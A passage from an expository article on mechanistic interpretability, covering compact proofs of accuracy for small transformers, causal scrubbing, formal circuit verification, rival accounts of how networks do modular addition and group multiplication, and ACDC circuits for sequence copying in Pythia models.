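So the head attends mainly to the largest number and copies it to the output. The order of the numbers also changes the scores slightly, and the last number has a small effect on the logits that doesn't pass through the head. When Gross and colleagues replaced the order-dependent part of the scores with zeros, average accuracy hardly changed (99.93%).

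Both tables cover all 64 numbers, including combinations that no experiment used. But they don't yet prove that the network answers every list correctly, because several small contributions could add up to a wrong answer.

### From an attention gap to a guaranteed answer

A simplified calculation shows how to rule that out. It uses typical values from one of the networks, rounded and treated as strict limits, and ignores the two small effects for now. It assumes that the score rises by at least 1.2 per step, that full attention to the largest number would put its logit at least 7 above every other, and that full attention to a smaller number would put a wrong logit at most 43 above the correct one.

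Let g be the gap between the largest number and the next largest. In the worst case, all three other numbers are exactly g below the largest, so the largest receives attention of at least

p = 1 / (1 + 3e^(−1.2g))

and the correct logit exceeds every wrong one by at least

7p − 43(1 − p)

For g = 3, p is 0.92 and the margin is 3.2, so the answer must be right. This covers 50, 47, 47, 47 and every other list in which the smaller numbers are at least 3 below the largest. For g = 2, the margin is −3.7. The network may still answer correctly, but this argument doesn't prove that it will.

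Now suppose that the ignored parts could raise a wrong logit by as much as 4. A gap of 3 would no longer be enough, because its margin of 3.2 is less than 4, but a gap of 4 would be, because its margin is 5.8. Gross and colleagues use the term "pessimal ablation" for assigning the unexplained parts the values that do the most damage, rather than zeros or averages.

### Counting the cases

The simplest proof is to run the network on every list. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no explanation of how the network works, but each additional number in the list multiplies the work by at least 64.

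A shorter proof uses the structure of the attention head to cover many lists at once. Suppose the list is 9, 2, 5, 4, and consider one particular wrong answer. Each number pushes the output towards that answer (a positive amount) or away from it (a negative amount). We multiply each amount by the number's exponentiated attention score and add the results. If the sum is negative, the network avoids that wrong answer. Ignoring order, the sum for 9, 2, 5, 4 is halfway between the sums for 9, 2, 2, 4 and 9, 5, 5, 4, because all three lists have the same largest and last numbers. If those two sums are negative, the sum for 9, 2, 5, 4 must be too. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. It handles order by assuming the least favourable order.

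For lists of four digits from 0 to 9, this reduces 10,000 lists to 760 cases. (A case specifies the largest number, the last number, the third number and how often the third number occurs.) With numbers from 0 to 63, the saving grows quickly with the length of the list:

| Length of list | Possible lists | Cases to check | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.8 million | 178,816 | 95.3% |
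| 5 | 1.07 billion | 266,176 | 94.1% |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 702,976 | 91.4% |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 1,576,576 | 88.4% |

For the longer lists, Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, some of them with 128 possible numbers instead of 64. Running one of the networks on every list of length 20 would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the shorter proof took less than two minutes.

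### Shorter proofs, looser bounds

The remaining 100 of their 102 proof strategies are shorter still. They find the worst case for each part of the network separately, much as in the simplified calculation above, so they don't have to go through every combination of three numbers. However, these worst cases may be incompatible. The attention may be least favourable when the last number is 3, and the direct contribution when it is 60, but no list ends in both. Adding the two worst cases then gives a bound that is valid but more pessimistic than it needs to be.

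For lists of four, the basic version of this proof certified an average accuracy of only 34.9%. One fix is to find the effects that barely depend on a particular number, average them over that number, and combine the average with the other effects before looking for the worst case. This raised the certified accuracy to 70.2%. The proof took about 2²¹ arithmetic operations, compared with 2²⁵ for the proof in the table and 2⁴⁷ for running every list.

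Short proofs rely more heavily on the explanation, so they test it more severely. Some of them replace the table of attention scores with the single pattern "larger numbers get more attention". In the average network, this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next strongest one, but the ratio varied between networks. Among proofs of the same type, networks with a higher ratio tended to get tighter bounds. In the type of proof where this trend was clearest, the ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

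Across different types of proof the relationship reverses. Proofs that use more of the explanation give worse bounds because they also leave out more of the network's details, and each omission loosens the bound. A bound is therefore informative about an explanation only when compared with bounds from other proofs of similar length. For this reason, Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat compact proofs as a way to score an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

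### What the theorem covers

The theorem gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy. Each strategy consists of a program that computes this bound from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that the bound holds for any network with this architecture. If a network found the largest number in some other way, the bound would probably be low but still true, so Gross and colleagues could apply the same strategies to all 151 networks without first checking that each used the same mechanism. A high bound from a very short proof is good evidence for the mechanism, because the proof's shortcuts would lower the bound much more if the parts of the network behaved differently. The proof that certifies 95.3% is weaker evidence, because it uses little of the explanation beyond the way the network divides into parts and the small effect of order.

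Sampling estimates average accuracy better than the proofs do. A thousand correct answers on random lists would put the error rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, whereas the proof for lists of 20 guarantees only that the error rate is at most 11.6%. Gross and colleagues used sampling to estimate the networks' true accuracy at about 99.5%. But the proof identifies a set of lists on which the answer is certain to be right, even if an adversary picks the list from that set. It also gives a lower bound on accuracy for any other distribution over lists, although the bound could be zero if all the probability fell on lists outside the set.

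The guarantee still has a small gap, because the proof assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, while computers round. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the rounding error, but they leave this to future work.

### How small errors add up

The shortest proofs use approximations that leave out small remainders, so they have to bound the remainders' combined effect. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. In one network, Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix and asked how much the product of the four remainders could change the difference between two scores. The true maximum was 1.85. They then bounded this maximum in several ways that use less information.

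The last column below shows how far the largest number must exceed the others to cancel the error. Each value is the corresponding figure divided by √32, as the network does with its scores, and then by 1.24, the rise in score per step.

| Method | Maximum error | Gap needed to cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate it exactly | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Use the most that the product of the remainders can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.5 |
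| Multiply the most that each remainder can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four remainders | 2,732 | 390 |

No two numbers from 0 to 63 are 390 apart, so the last bound guarantees nothing. The actual error is tiny because the remainders look like random noise, and their effects mostly cancel. A bound that considers each matrix separately has to allow for every error reinforcing the one before. Multiplying the matrices together would rule this out, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that computation.

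Gross and colleagues found a better inequality, which gave a bound as low as 5.67 without multiplying out all four remainders. A version that needed even less computation gave a bound of 97. Proofs using this version certified an average accuracy of 31.6%, compared with 67.5% for otherwise similar proofs that used the better inequality.

This is a serious problem for larger models. Treating the four matrices separately inflated the error by a factor of about 23 (43 instead of 1.85). If every group of four did the same, a chain of twenty matrices would inflate it by a factor of almost seven million. Real networks may not follow this pattern, but they have many more layers, and most also have MLP blocks, which these networks lack. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why noise does not build up. In that case, even a correct explanation of everything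 systematic in a network might not yield a useful worst-case bound. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical behaviour instead.

### Resampling instead of the worst case

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests similar hypotheses but doesn't consider the worst case. The researchers first write a hypothesis as a diagram showing which parts of the network matter and what each one represents. An algorithm then works backwards from the output, replacing each activation with one from a randomly chosen input that is equivalent under the hypothesis. For parts that supposedly don't matter, the replacement can come from any input. If the hypothesis is right, performance should stay the same on average.

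One hypothesis about the network for finding the largest number is that the head's output depends only on that number. On the list 9, 2, 5, 4, we could then replace the head's output with its output on 1, 9, 7, 3, since 9 is the largest number in both. We could also replace the direct contribution of the 4 with that of the last number in any other list. The network should still output 9.

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. They hypothesised that two heads check whether the string opens correctly and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and that a third checks whether a bracket ever closes before it has opened. On their scale, 100% is the original network's performance and 0% is its performance when the labels are shuffled. The hypothesis scored 88% with further detail about how the first two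 heads make their check, 84% with detail about the third head instead, and 72% with both. More specific claims permit more replacements, so each mistaken detail has more chances to lower the score. For a different network, which continues repeated sequences in text, a simple account scored 35% and a revised one 86%.

Such percentages are hard to interpret. A few months after publication, one author wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean," and said they had been wrong to think they did. A score of 72% does show that the explanation is incomplete or wrong somewhere. A high score is less conclusive because, as Redwood Research note, the method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the dataset. If every list were in ascending order, for example, "the largest number" and "the last number" would score equally well. An incomplete hypothesis can also score too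 highly if it leaves out parts of the network that usually hurt performance.

A causal scrubbing score supports a claim about the average effect of the permitted replacements on one dataset. If a replacement flips the answer once in a thousand runs, the average barely changes, but a proof has to treat that case as a failure. A proof may also fail because of a combination of errors that never occurs, so a loose bound doesn't refute an explanation the way a poor scrubbing score does. Causal scrubbing has a practical advantage for large models because random replacements let ordinary noise cancel, but this averaging is also why it gives no guarantee for an individual input.

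### Formal verification of circuits

Researchers have since written compact proofs for networks trained on group multiplication. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, took a different route and verified that a circuit agrees with the full network. They worked with image models, whose inputs vary continuously, so that even a tiny region contains infinitely many of them. Around each of several chosen images, they define a region containing every image within a small distance ε. The circuit must satisfy

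‖circuit(z) − network(z)‖ ≤ δ for every image z in these regions

where the activations outside the circuit stay fixed at constant values. To check this, they join the circuit and the network into one larger network with a shared input, then use an existing verification program to search for an image on which the two outputs differ by more than δ. If the program proves that there is none, the circuit is faithful throughout the regions. They also verify a second property, in which the image stays the same and the activations outside the circuit take every value that they could have on some region of inputs. This addresses the worry that a circuit works only for one choice of replacement values.

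Hadad and colleagues report that circuits selected by sampling can lose their faithfulness under infinitesimal changes to the input. Their own circuits are guaranteed to stay faithful, but only in the neighbourhoods of the chosen images, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a new photograph outside them. Verification programs also often replace exact calculations with bounds to save time, so they too may fail to prove something that is true. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) approaches verification more abstractly. It requires the way an explanation divides up a model to be consistent with the model's observed behaviour, and proposes restructuring models into simpler parts without changing what they compute.

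More than one circuit can match a network on every possible input. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and always outputs x₂. Its components are combined by exclusive or, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. One component outputs x₂ directly, so it is a perfectly faithful circuit on its own. Another component outputs x₁, and a third outputs the exclusive or of x₁ and x₂. Combining these two cancels x₁ and leaves x₂. The two circuits share no components and compute the answer in different ways, yet both match the full network on all four inputs.

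## Modular addition and group multiplication: rival accounts of the same networks

A network that adds two numbers modulo 113 has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers can check its output on every one. Those outputs don't show how the network computes its answers. Several teams have studied networks that do this kind of arithmetic almost perfectly, and found some that reach the same answers by different methods. Two of the teams also gave incompatible accounts of networks built to the same design.

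### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the input pairs. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, a delayed improvement called grokking.

Their account treats each number as an angle, as on a clock face. On a clock with 12 positions, each step is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1. And 10 + 3 is indeed 1 modulo 12. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle and combines them using two identities from trigonometry:

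cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For 10 and 3, cos(A + B) is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and sin(A + B) is (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so A + B points to 30°, the angle for 1. Each possible answer then gets a logit of cos(A + B − C), where C is that answer's angle. The logit is 1 for the correct answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 0 and 2, and −1 for 7, on the opposite side of the clock.

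With 113 positions, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so a wrong answer next to the correct one would get a logit of 0.998. The network separates them by using several clocks at once. On clock k, one step is k/113 of a full turn, and this network uses k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The correct answer gets 1 on every clock, while a wrong answer that scores high on one tends to score low on others. If the five clocks counted equally, the correct answer would total 5 and its neighbours about −2.

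Nanda and colleagues support this account with patterns in the weights and with ablations. The vectors for the 113 numbers have sizeable components at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network use five of them. The map from MLP neurons to logits consists almost entirely of one sine and one cosine wave per frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits, and replacing the logits with this sum slightly improves performance. Ablating the five frequencies reduces performance to chance, while ablating the other 95% of frequencies slightly improves it.

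The account also explains why accuracy on unseen pairs jumped during training. Nanda and colleagues measured how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well they did without them. Both measures changed smoothly before the jump. The network had been building the general method for some time, and accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with it.

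### Two ways to use the same circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a standard one-layer transformer and a variant with constant attention, which always weighs the two numbers in the same way, on addition modulo 59. Both arranged the numbers in circles. The standard transformer used the clock algorithm, but the variant used its circles differently.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle. On a clock with 12 positions, 6 + 7 and 10 + 3 both make 1. The midpoint of 6 and 7 lies at 195° from the centre, and the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies directly opposite, at 15°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can identify the sum by finding the nearest line. The regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza. The pizza algorithm needs only an operation similar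 to taking an absolute value. This is easy for ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The clock algorithm has to multiply, and the standard transformer uses attention for that.

The two algorithms give the answer c these logits:

clock: cos(A + B − C)

pizza: |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C)

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, whereas the clock algorithm's output is equally strong for both. For 1 + 7 the factor is zero, because 1 and 7 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. The same is true of 2 + 8, so a network that uses the pizza algorithm on a single circle can't distinguish the two sums. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. Using several circles fixes this, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another.

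This gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the algorithms apart. When they removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network, it got 32.8% of pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers. The standard transformer's accuracy did not depend on the difference. They also slightly changed the vector for each number and compared the effects on the logits. The effects were almost identical in the constant-attention network, as they should be if only the midpoint matters, but not in the standard transformer.

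With one circle isolated in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. The clock formula explains that much because it is one of the pizza formula's two factors. A researcher who knew only about the clock mechanism could have taken the 75% to mean that the network used a noisy version of it.

Some networks learned other algorithms. Some ran several imperfect versions of the pizza in parallel, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Small changes to a network's width or attention strength could switch it between the clock and the pizza. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe the finding as the recovery of "the learned algorithm", which they identify as trigonometric identities that implement modular addition. That description fits the clock and arguably the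 pizza, but it doesn't distinguish between them.

### From clocks to shuffled cards

Modular addition is one case of group multiplication. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, where one member changes nothing and every member has an inverse that undoes it. The rule must also be associative, so brackets don't matter. The numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards form another, called S₅, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, and the order matters. A network trained on S₅ receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

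In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed a mechanism for every finite group. It relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each member of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the members. With three cards, for example, we can put one card at each corner of an equilateral triangle. Every shuffle is then a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix describes. Five cards need a similar figure with five corners in four dimensions, so the matrices are 4 × 4. Mathematicians call this the standard representation. The sign representation assigns +1 to a shuffle that takes an even number of swaps and −1 to one that takes an odd number. Both are irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller representations.

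According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up the matrices for the two inputs and multiplies them. For each possible answer, it multiplies the result by the matrix for the answer's inverse and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. This total, called the trace, is largest when the answer is correct, because the product is then the matrix that changes nothing. In the standard representation of S₅, the trace is the number of cards that the answer puts in the right place, minus one. It is 4 for the correct answer and 2 for an answer with two cards swapped. The clock algorithm is a special case of this method. For addition modulo 113, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(A + B − C), which is twice the clock algorithm's logit.

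In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces from the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Of its 128 neurons, 119 were used only for the standard representation and 7 only for the sign, while 2 were always off. Ablating the part of the neurons' activity that matched the product of the two standard matrices destroyed the network's performance. They repeated the analysis for seven groups and two architectures, with four random seeds each. All the networks seemed to use the algorithm, though different networks used different representations.

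The account was weakest on multiplication, because it did not explain how ReLU neurons, which add their inputs and set negative results to zero, would multiply two matrices. In the neurons that handled the standard representation, the product of the two input matrices accounted for only 11.3% of the variance. The input matrices taken separately accounted for most of the rest, and 12.1% was not explained by any of the three.

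### The coset account

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained networks of the same design on shuffles of five and six cards and reached a different conclusion. They plotted how strongly each shuffle activated a neuron and saw only a few distinct values. Shuffles with the same value had something in common.

They shared a coset. A subgroup is a part of a group that is closed under combination, such as all the shuffles that leave the first card in place. Combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed shuffle produces a coset, such as all the shuffles that move the first card to third place. Knowing that a shuffle belongs to such a coset therefore gives partial information about it.

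An example with three cards, numbered by their starting places, shows how a neuron might use these facts. Suppose the first shuffle swaps places 1 and 2 and the second swaps places 2 and 3. Together they move card 1 to place 3, card 2 to place 1 and card 3 to place 2. Suppose also that places 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 0 and −1, and consider a neuron for the fact "1 goes to 1". Its input is the value of the place from which the second shuffle fills place 1, minus the value of the place to which the first shuffle sends card 1. The second shuffle leaves place 1 alone, so the first value is 1. The first shuffle sends card 1 to place 2, so the second value is 0. The difference is 1, so the neuron fires and lowers the logit of every answer that leaves card 1 in place 1, relative to the other answers.

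For a neuron that represents the true fact "1 goes to 3", both numbers are 0 and it stays off. The two numbers always cancel when the fact is true, because both then refer to the same place. When the fact is false, the difference may be negative, and the ReLU then turns it into zero. A second neuron with the signs reversed can detect these cases. Five cards have 25 such facts, which are enough to identify any shuffle.

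Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence also fits this account. If a network rules out answers that put cards in the wrong place, its logits will correlate with the number of cards in the right place, and so with the trace, whether or not it multiplies matrices. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except in the sign representation, where it just means multiplying +1s and −1s. They also found that neurons associated with the same coset had similar effects on the logits, with an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons that shared only the type of subgroup, the average was −0.2%, although such neurons often used the same representation. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this difference. These incompatible accounts led Ayonrinde and Jaburi to ask for criteria for choosing between explanations.

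### Interventions that several accounts predict

Stander and colleagues tested their account with four interventions on 128 networks, and the results matched all four predictions. If the neurons work by cancellation, reversing the sign of one shuffle's contribution should ruin performance, but reversing both should do no harm. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should improve performance, because the ReLU sets negative differences to zero and the absolute value doesn't. Exchanging the vectors for the first and second inputs should ruin performance, because they encode different facts.

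These look like the right kind of test, because the researchers derived each one from the hypothesis instead of running more of the same examples. However, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from the whole group and the one that contains only 0. A network can't be using the coset algorithm there, but the results went the same way:

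| Intervention | Accuracy, shuffles of five cards | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the vectors for first and second inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both contributions | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one contribution | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The absolute value also greatly reduced the loss (the error that training minimises) in both. So the interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was only weak evidence for it, because networks with another mechanism also pass. Exchanging the inputs to a shuffle network would worsen its performance with almost any method, since the order of the shuffles matters.

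### A set of vectors that change places

Wu and colleagues then found structure that both earlier accounts had missed. The seemingly arbitrary numbers 1, 0 and −1 in the three-card example can be obtained from the triangle by choosing a direction and measuring how far each corner lies along it. A shuffle rearranges the corners, so its matrix permutes a fixed set of vectors. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set, where ρ (rho) is the usual symbol for a representation. For the standard representation of S₅, the ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

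This explains both teams' findings. A neuron's numbers come from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues found. These numbers also depend only on where one corner goes, so they are constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's response to one of its inputs has both properties exactly when it comes from a ρ-set in this way.

The new part is that all the neurons for a representation measure along the same direction. Every pair of vectors in the ρ-set has a neuron (or several with the same total weight), and the neuron's effect on the logits comes from the same pair. With three cards there are nine pairs, and in the example the nine neurons output six 0s, two 1s and a 2. For any other two shuffles, they would output the same nine values in a different order. The correct answer therefore beats the others by the same margin on every input.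 This property is called bi-equivariance. If a network follows this mechanism exactly, one correct answer proves that all 14,400 are correct.

Neither earlier account implies this. The matrix account identified the representations but did not explain the ReLU step. The coset account explained when a neuron is off, but many sets of numbers would cancel in the right cases. Some of those sets would also nearly cancel in the wrong cases, leaving the correct answer with almost no advantage. The coset account also did not explain why each neuron uses only one irreducible representation, since a function that is constant on cosets often mixes several.

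The unified account also explains why networks learn some representations more often than others. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on S₅ and found that they learned the standard representation much more often than its product with the sign representation, although both have four dimensions. The smallest ρ-set for the standard representation has five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons. The smallest set for the product representation has ten vectors, so its circuit needs 100. A six-dimensional representation that none of the 50 networks learned would need 400. Wu and colleagues report that ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them, while ranking by dimension does not. The frequencies were already public, so this wasn't a prediction, but nobody had adjusted the ρ-sets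 to fit them.

### Turning the accounts into accuracy bounds

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅, all of which answered correctly on every input. They then converted the explanations into compact proofs, using the method that Gross and colleagues introduced for networks that find the largest number in a list.

For the ρ-set account, a program builds an idealised version of the network that follows the account exactly. Because of bi-equivariance, running this version once gives its margin on all inputs. The program then calculates a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones for each input. If the margin exceeds the limit, the real network's answer must be correct. For the coset account, the program replaces each neuron's values with their averages over the cosets and assumes the worst case for everything the account doesn't specify.

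| Method | Average accuracy proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-set account, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| ρ-set account, the 55 networks that fit it | 91.7% | not reported |

Using the ρ-set account, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. For about half of the networks, they proved nothing. The time saving is modest because the group is small, but it should grow with larger groups. For a fixed number of neurons, the computation needed to run every input rises with the cube of the group's size, while the computation needed for the proof rises with the square. The reported times exclude the search for the description of each network that the proof needs. One step of that search was unreliable, so they ran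 it several times and kept the description that gave the best bound. This cannot make a bound false, because the program does not assume that the description is correct.

The 0% for cosets shows that the coset account leaves a lot open, but doesn't refute it. The networks do have the coset pattern, and Wu and colleagues accept that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. They report no separate test of the matrix account. One would be hard to construct, because an idealised network needs a definite ReLU step, which that account doesn't provide.

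When they inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many didn't work as the account describes. In some, the neurons for a representation did not all measure along the same direction, and in others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Of the 100 networks, 45 departed from the account in one of these ways, and researchers still don't fully understand how those 45 work. Yet all 100 are perfectly accurate and have the patterns that the two earlier teams described. For the group of 60 even shuffles of five cards, 78% of the networks departed from the account.

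The ρ-set account also doesn't apply directly to modular addition. There the set would consist of 113 points on a circle, and a neuron for every pair would mean 12,769 neurons, while the network that Nanda and colleagues studied had 512. Wu and colleagues describe a finding by Yip, Agrawal and Gross (2024) that networks use a cheaper trick here. Each neuron measures along a different direction in the circle, and the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

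∫ cos(C + 2φ) × ReLU(cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ)) dφ

where φ, the neuron's direction, runs around the full circle. The result is proportional to |cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C), which is the pizza formula. The pizza algorithm and the ρ-set circuit thus have the same general form, a sum over ReLU neurons that compare the two inputs, but only the ρ-set circuit has the same margin on every input.

### One algorithm for every network?

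Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, argues that researchers should look for what independently trained networks share rather than the circuit in any one of them. His method finds a small set of directions in a network's activity, called a core. The network can still perform the task with only the core, and fails without it. He applied the method to three two-layer transformers that had learned addition modulo 53 from different random seeds. In each core, he fitted a matrix to the effect of adding 1. Once the networks answered unseen pairs correctly, the matrix's eigenvalues lay on the unit circle, which means it rotates the activity without shrinking or stretching it. All three networks used rotations, though each used a different set.

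This is a real regularity, but it follows largely from the task. Adding 1 fifty-three times returns every number to where it started. Any matrix that exactly turns the activity for each sum into the activity for the next must therefore change nothing after 53 applications, so all its eigenvalues lie on the unit circle. If a network had memorised all 2,809 answers and used a separate direction for each of the 53 sums, the matrix that moves each direction to the next would consist of 26 rotations and one direction that stays fixed. Schiffman's cores approached the same number, 26, after long training. So the eigenvalues show that the core represents the sum in a consistent cyclic way, but not whether the network used a clock, a pizza or a table to compute it.

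The idea of a shared core is more useful for explaining training. Many rotations can do the same job, and under weight decay, which penalises large weights, the penalty is smallest when the network spreads the job over all of them. This explains why the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50 when training continued with weight decay, and stayed small when Schiffman switched it off. He also derived a formula for the delay between memorising the training pairs and generalising to new ones. It predicts that the delay is inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, an exponent of −1, and the measured exponent was −0.95. These results could have contradicted his account, and they explain why networks differ in the rotations they use. They don't show that the clock and the pizza are one mechanism, and the addition experiments also tested only transformers.

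The unified account of S₅ differs in that it implies both of the earlier patterns and adds details that some networks don't match. A description that fits every network that succeeds at a task may reflect only what the task requires, not how the networks carry it out.

### What changed researchers' minds

Confirming results from more networks did not resolve the disagreement over S₅. Chughtai and colleagues had checked their account on 56 networks across seven groups, and Stander and colleagues had trained 228. Every additional network confirmed a real pattern, but the rival account could also fit most of the results.

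The accounts changed when researchers noticed details that the existing account didn't predict. Stander and colleagues plotted a single neuron and saw that its values fell into a few narrow clusters. They then compared every neuron with all 156 subgroups of S₅ to find which subgroup each matched. Wu and colleagues asked which combinations of matrix entries each neuron used, which the matrix account had left open. They guessed one relation between a neuron's weights by analogy with modular addition, then confirmed it in the networks. Failed proofs led them to the networks that don't fit their account.

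Having many networks helped only once there was a test that some could fail. If 45% of networks are exceptions, a random sample of five has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Both earlier teams had far more than five networks, so if theirs varied as much as Wu and colleagues' networks, their samples already included exceptions. But the teams looked for single representations and for cosets, and the exceptions have both, so these checks would not have revealed them.

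## Copying a repeated sequence: different circuits, one mechanism

Researchers can't list every input to a language model, as they can for a network that adds two numbers, so they have to extract a circuit from a sample of prompts. Different samples often give different circuits. The model may be using several mechanisms, or several circuits may carry out the same one. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these possibilities apart on a simple copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

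Each prompt consists of five random words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word. In a shortened version, it should continue "lamp river stone cloud lamp river" with "stone". The words are unrelated in meaning, so the model has to rely on the repetition.

The study used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each word occurs in it and sort the words into four bands, from rare to common. Each band contains 703 lower-case words with the same mix of lengths, enough for about 3 × 10⁴⁵ different prompts. In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt come from one band. The fifth condition, the control, draws from all four bands in proportion to how common the words are. For each model and condition, the researchers generated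 three datasets and extracted a circuit from each, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models answered at least 92.9% of prompts correctly in every condition. The smallest answered 30% correctly on the rarest band and 67% on the most common.

### How ACDC extracts a circuit

The researchers used ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), an algorithm from 2023 that removes edges one at a time:

1. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version. Here, random words from the same band take the place of the second copy of the five words, so nothing repeats.
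2. Start with the whole network and choose an edge.
3. Replace the signal on that edge with its value from the corrupted prompt. Measure how much this changes the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the full network. (KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.)
4. If the change is below a threshold τ, leave the corrupted value in place permanently. Otherwise, restore the original signal and keep the edge.
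5. Move on to the next edge, and continue until every edge has had its turn.

The remaining edges form the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose one threshold per model, between 0.00025 and 0.0016, using only the control condition. The resulting circuits kept about 31% of the edges in the smallest model and 2.8% of the roughly 80,000 edges in the largest. When they corrupted the circuit and left everything else intact, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six.

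When a model has two routes for the same information, the circuit ACDC finds can depend on tiny differences between datasets. Suppose two heads both carry the word to be copied, and the threshold is 0.00063. On one dataset, removing the first head's edge changes the output by 0.0006, so ACDC deletes it. The second head is now the only route, so its edge stays. On another dataset, removing the first head's edge changes the output by 0.0007, so ACDC keeps it and may then delete the second head's edge, because the first head already carries the word. The two circuits then differ, although the model did the same thing on both datasets.

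### Signs of specialisation

The 75 circuits appear to specialise by word frequency. The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The gap is small, but it appears in all five models, and the confidence intervals exclude zero.

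In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also bigger than circuits for common words. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rare words. These differences alone don't show that the model has extra machinery for rare words.

### Whether the circuits transfer

A transfer test checks this by running a circuit extracted from one group of inputs on another group. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with what they call the universal core, the edges that ACDC had selected in all five conditions. They then added the edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. If the extra edges did something special for rare words, they should help much less with common ones.

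| Model | Gain on the same band (percentage points) | Gain on other bands | Second gain as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.2 | 9.9 | 81% |
| Pythia-160M | 30.4 | 28.2 | 93% |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 | 43.4 | 96% |
| Pythia-1B | 51.3 | 48.5 | 94% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 97% |

Equal numbers of random edges added only 1 to 3 points, so the gains come from edges that matter for copying. But those edges matter almost equally for all the bands.

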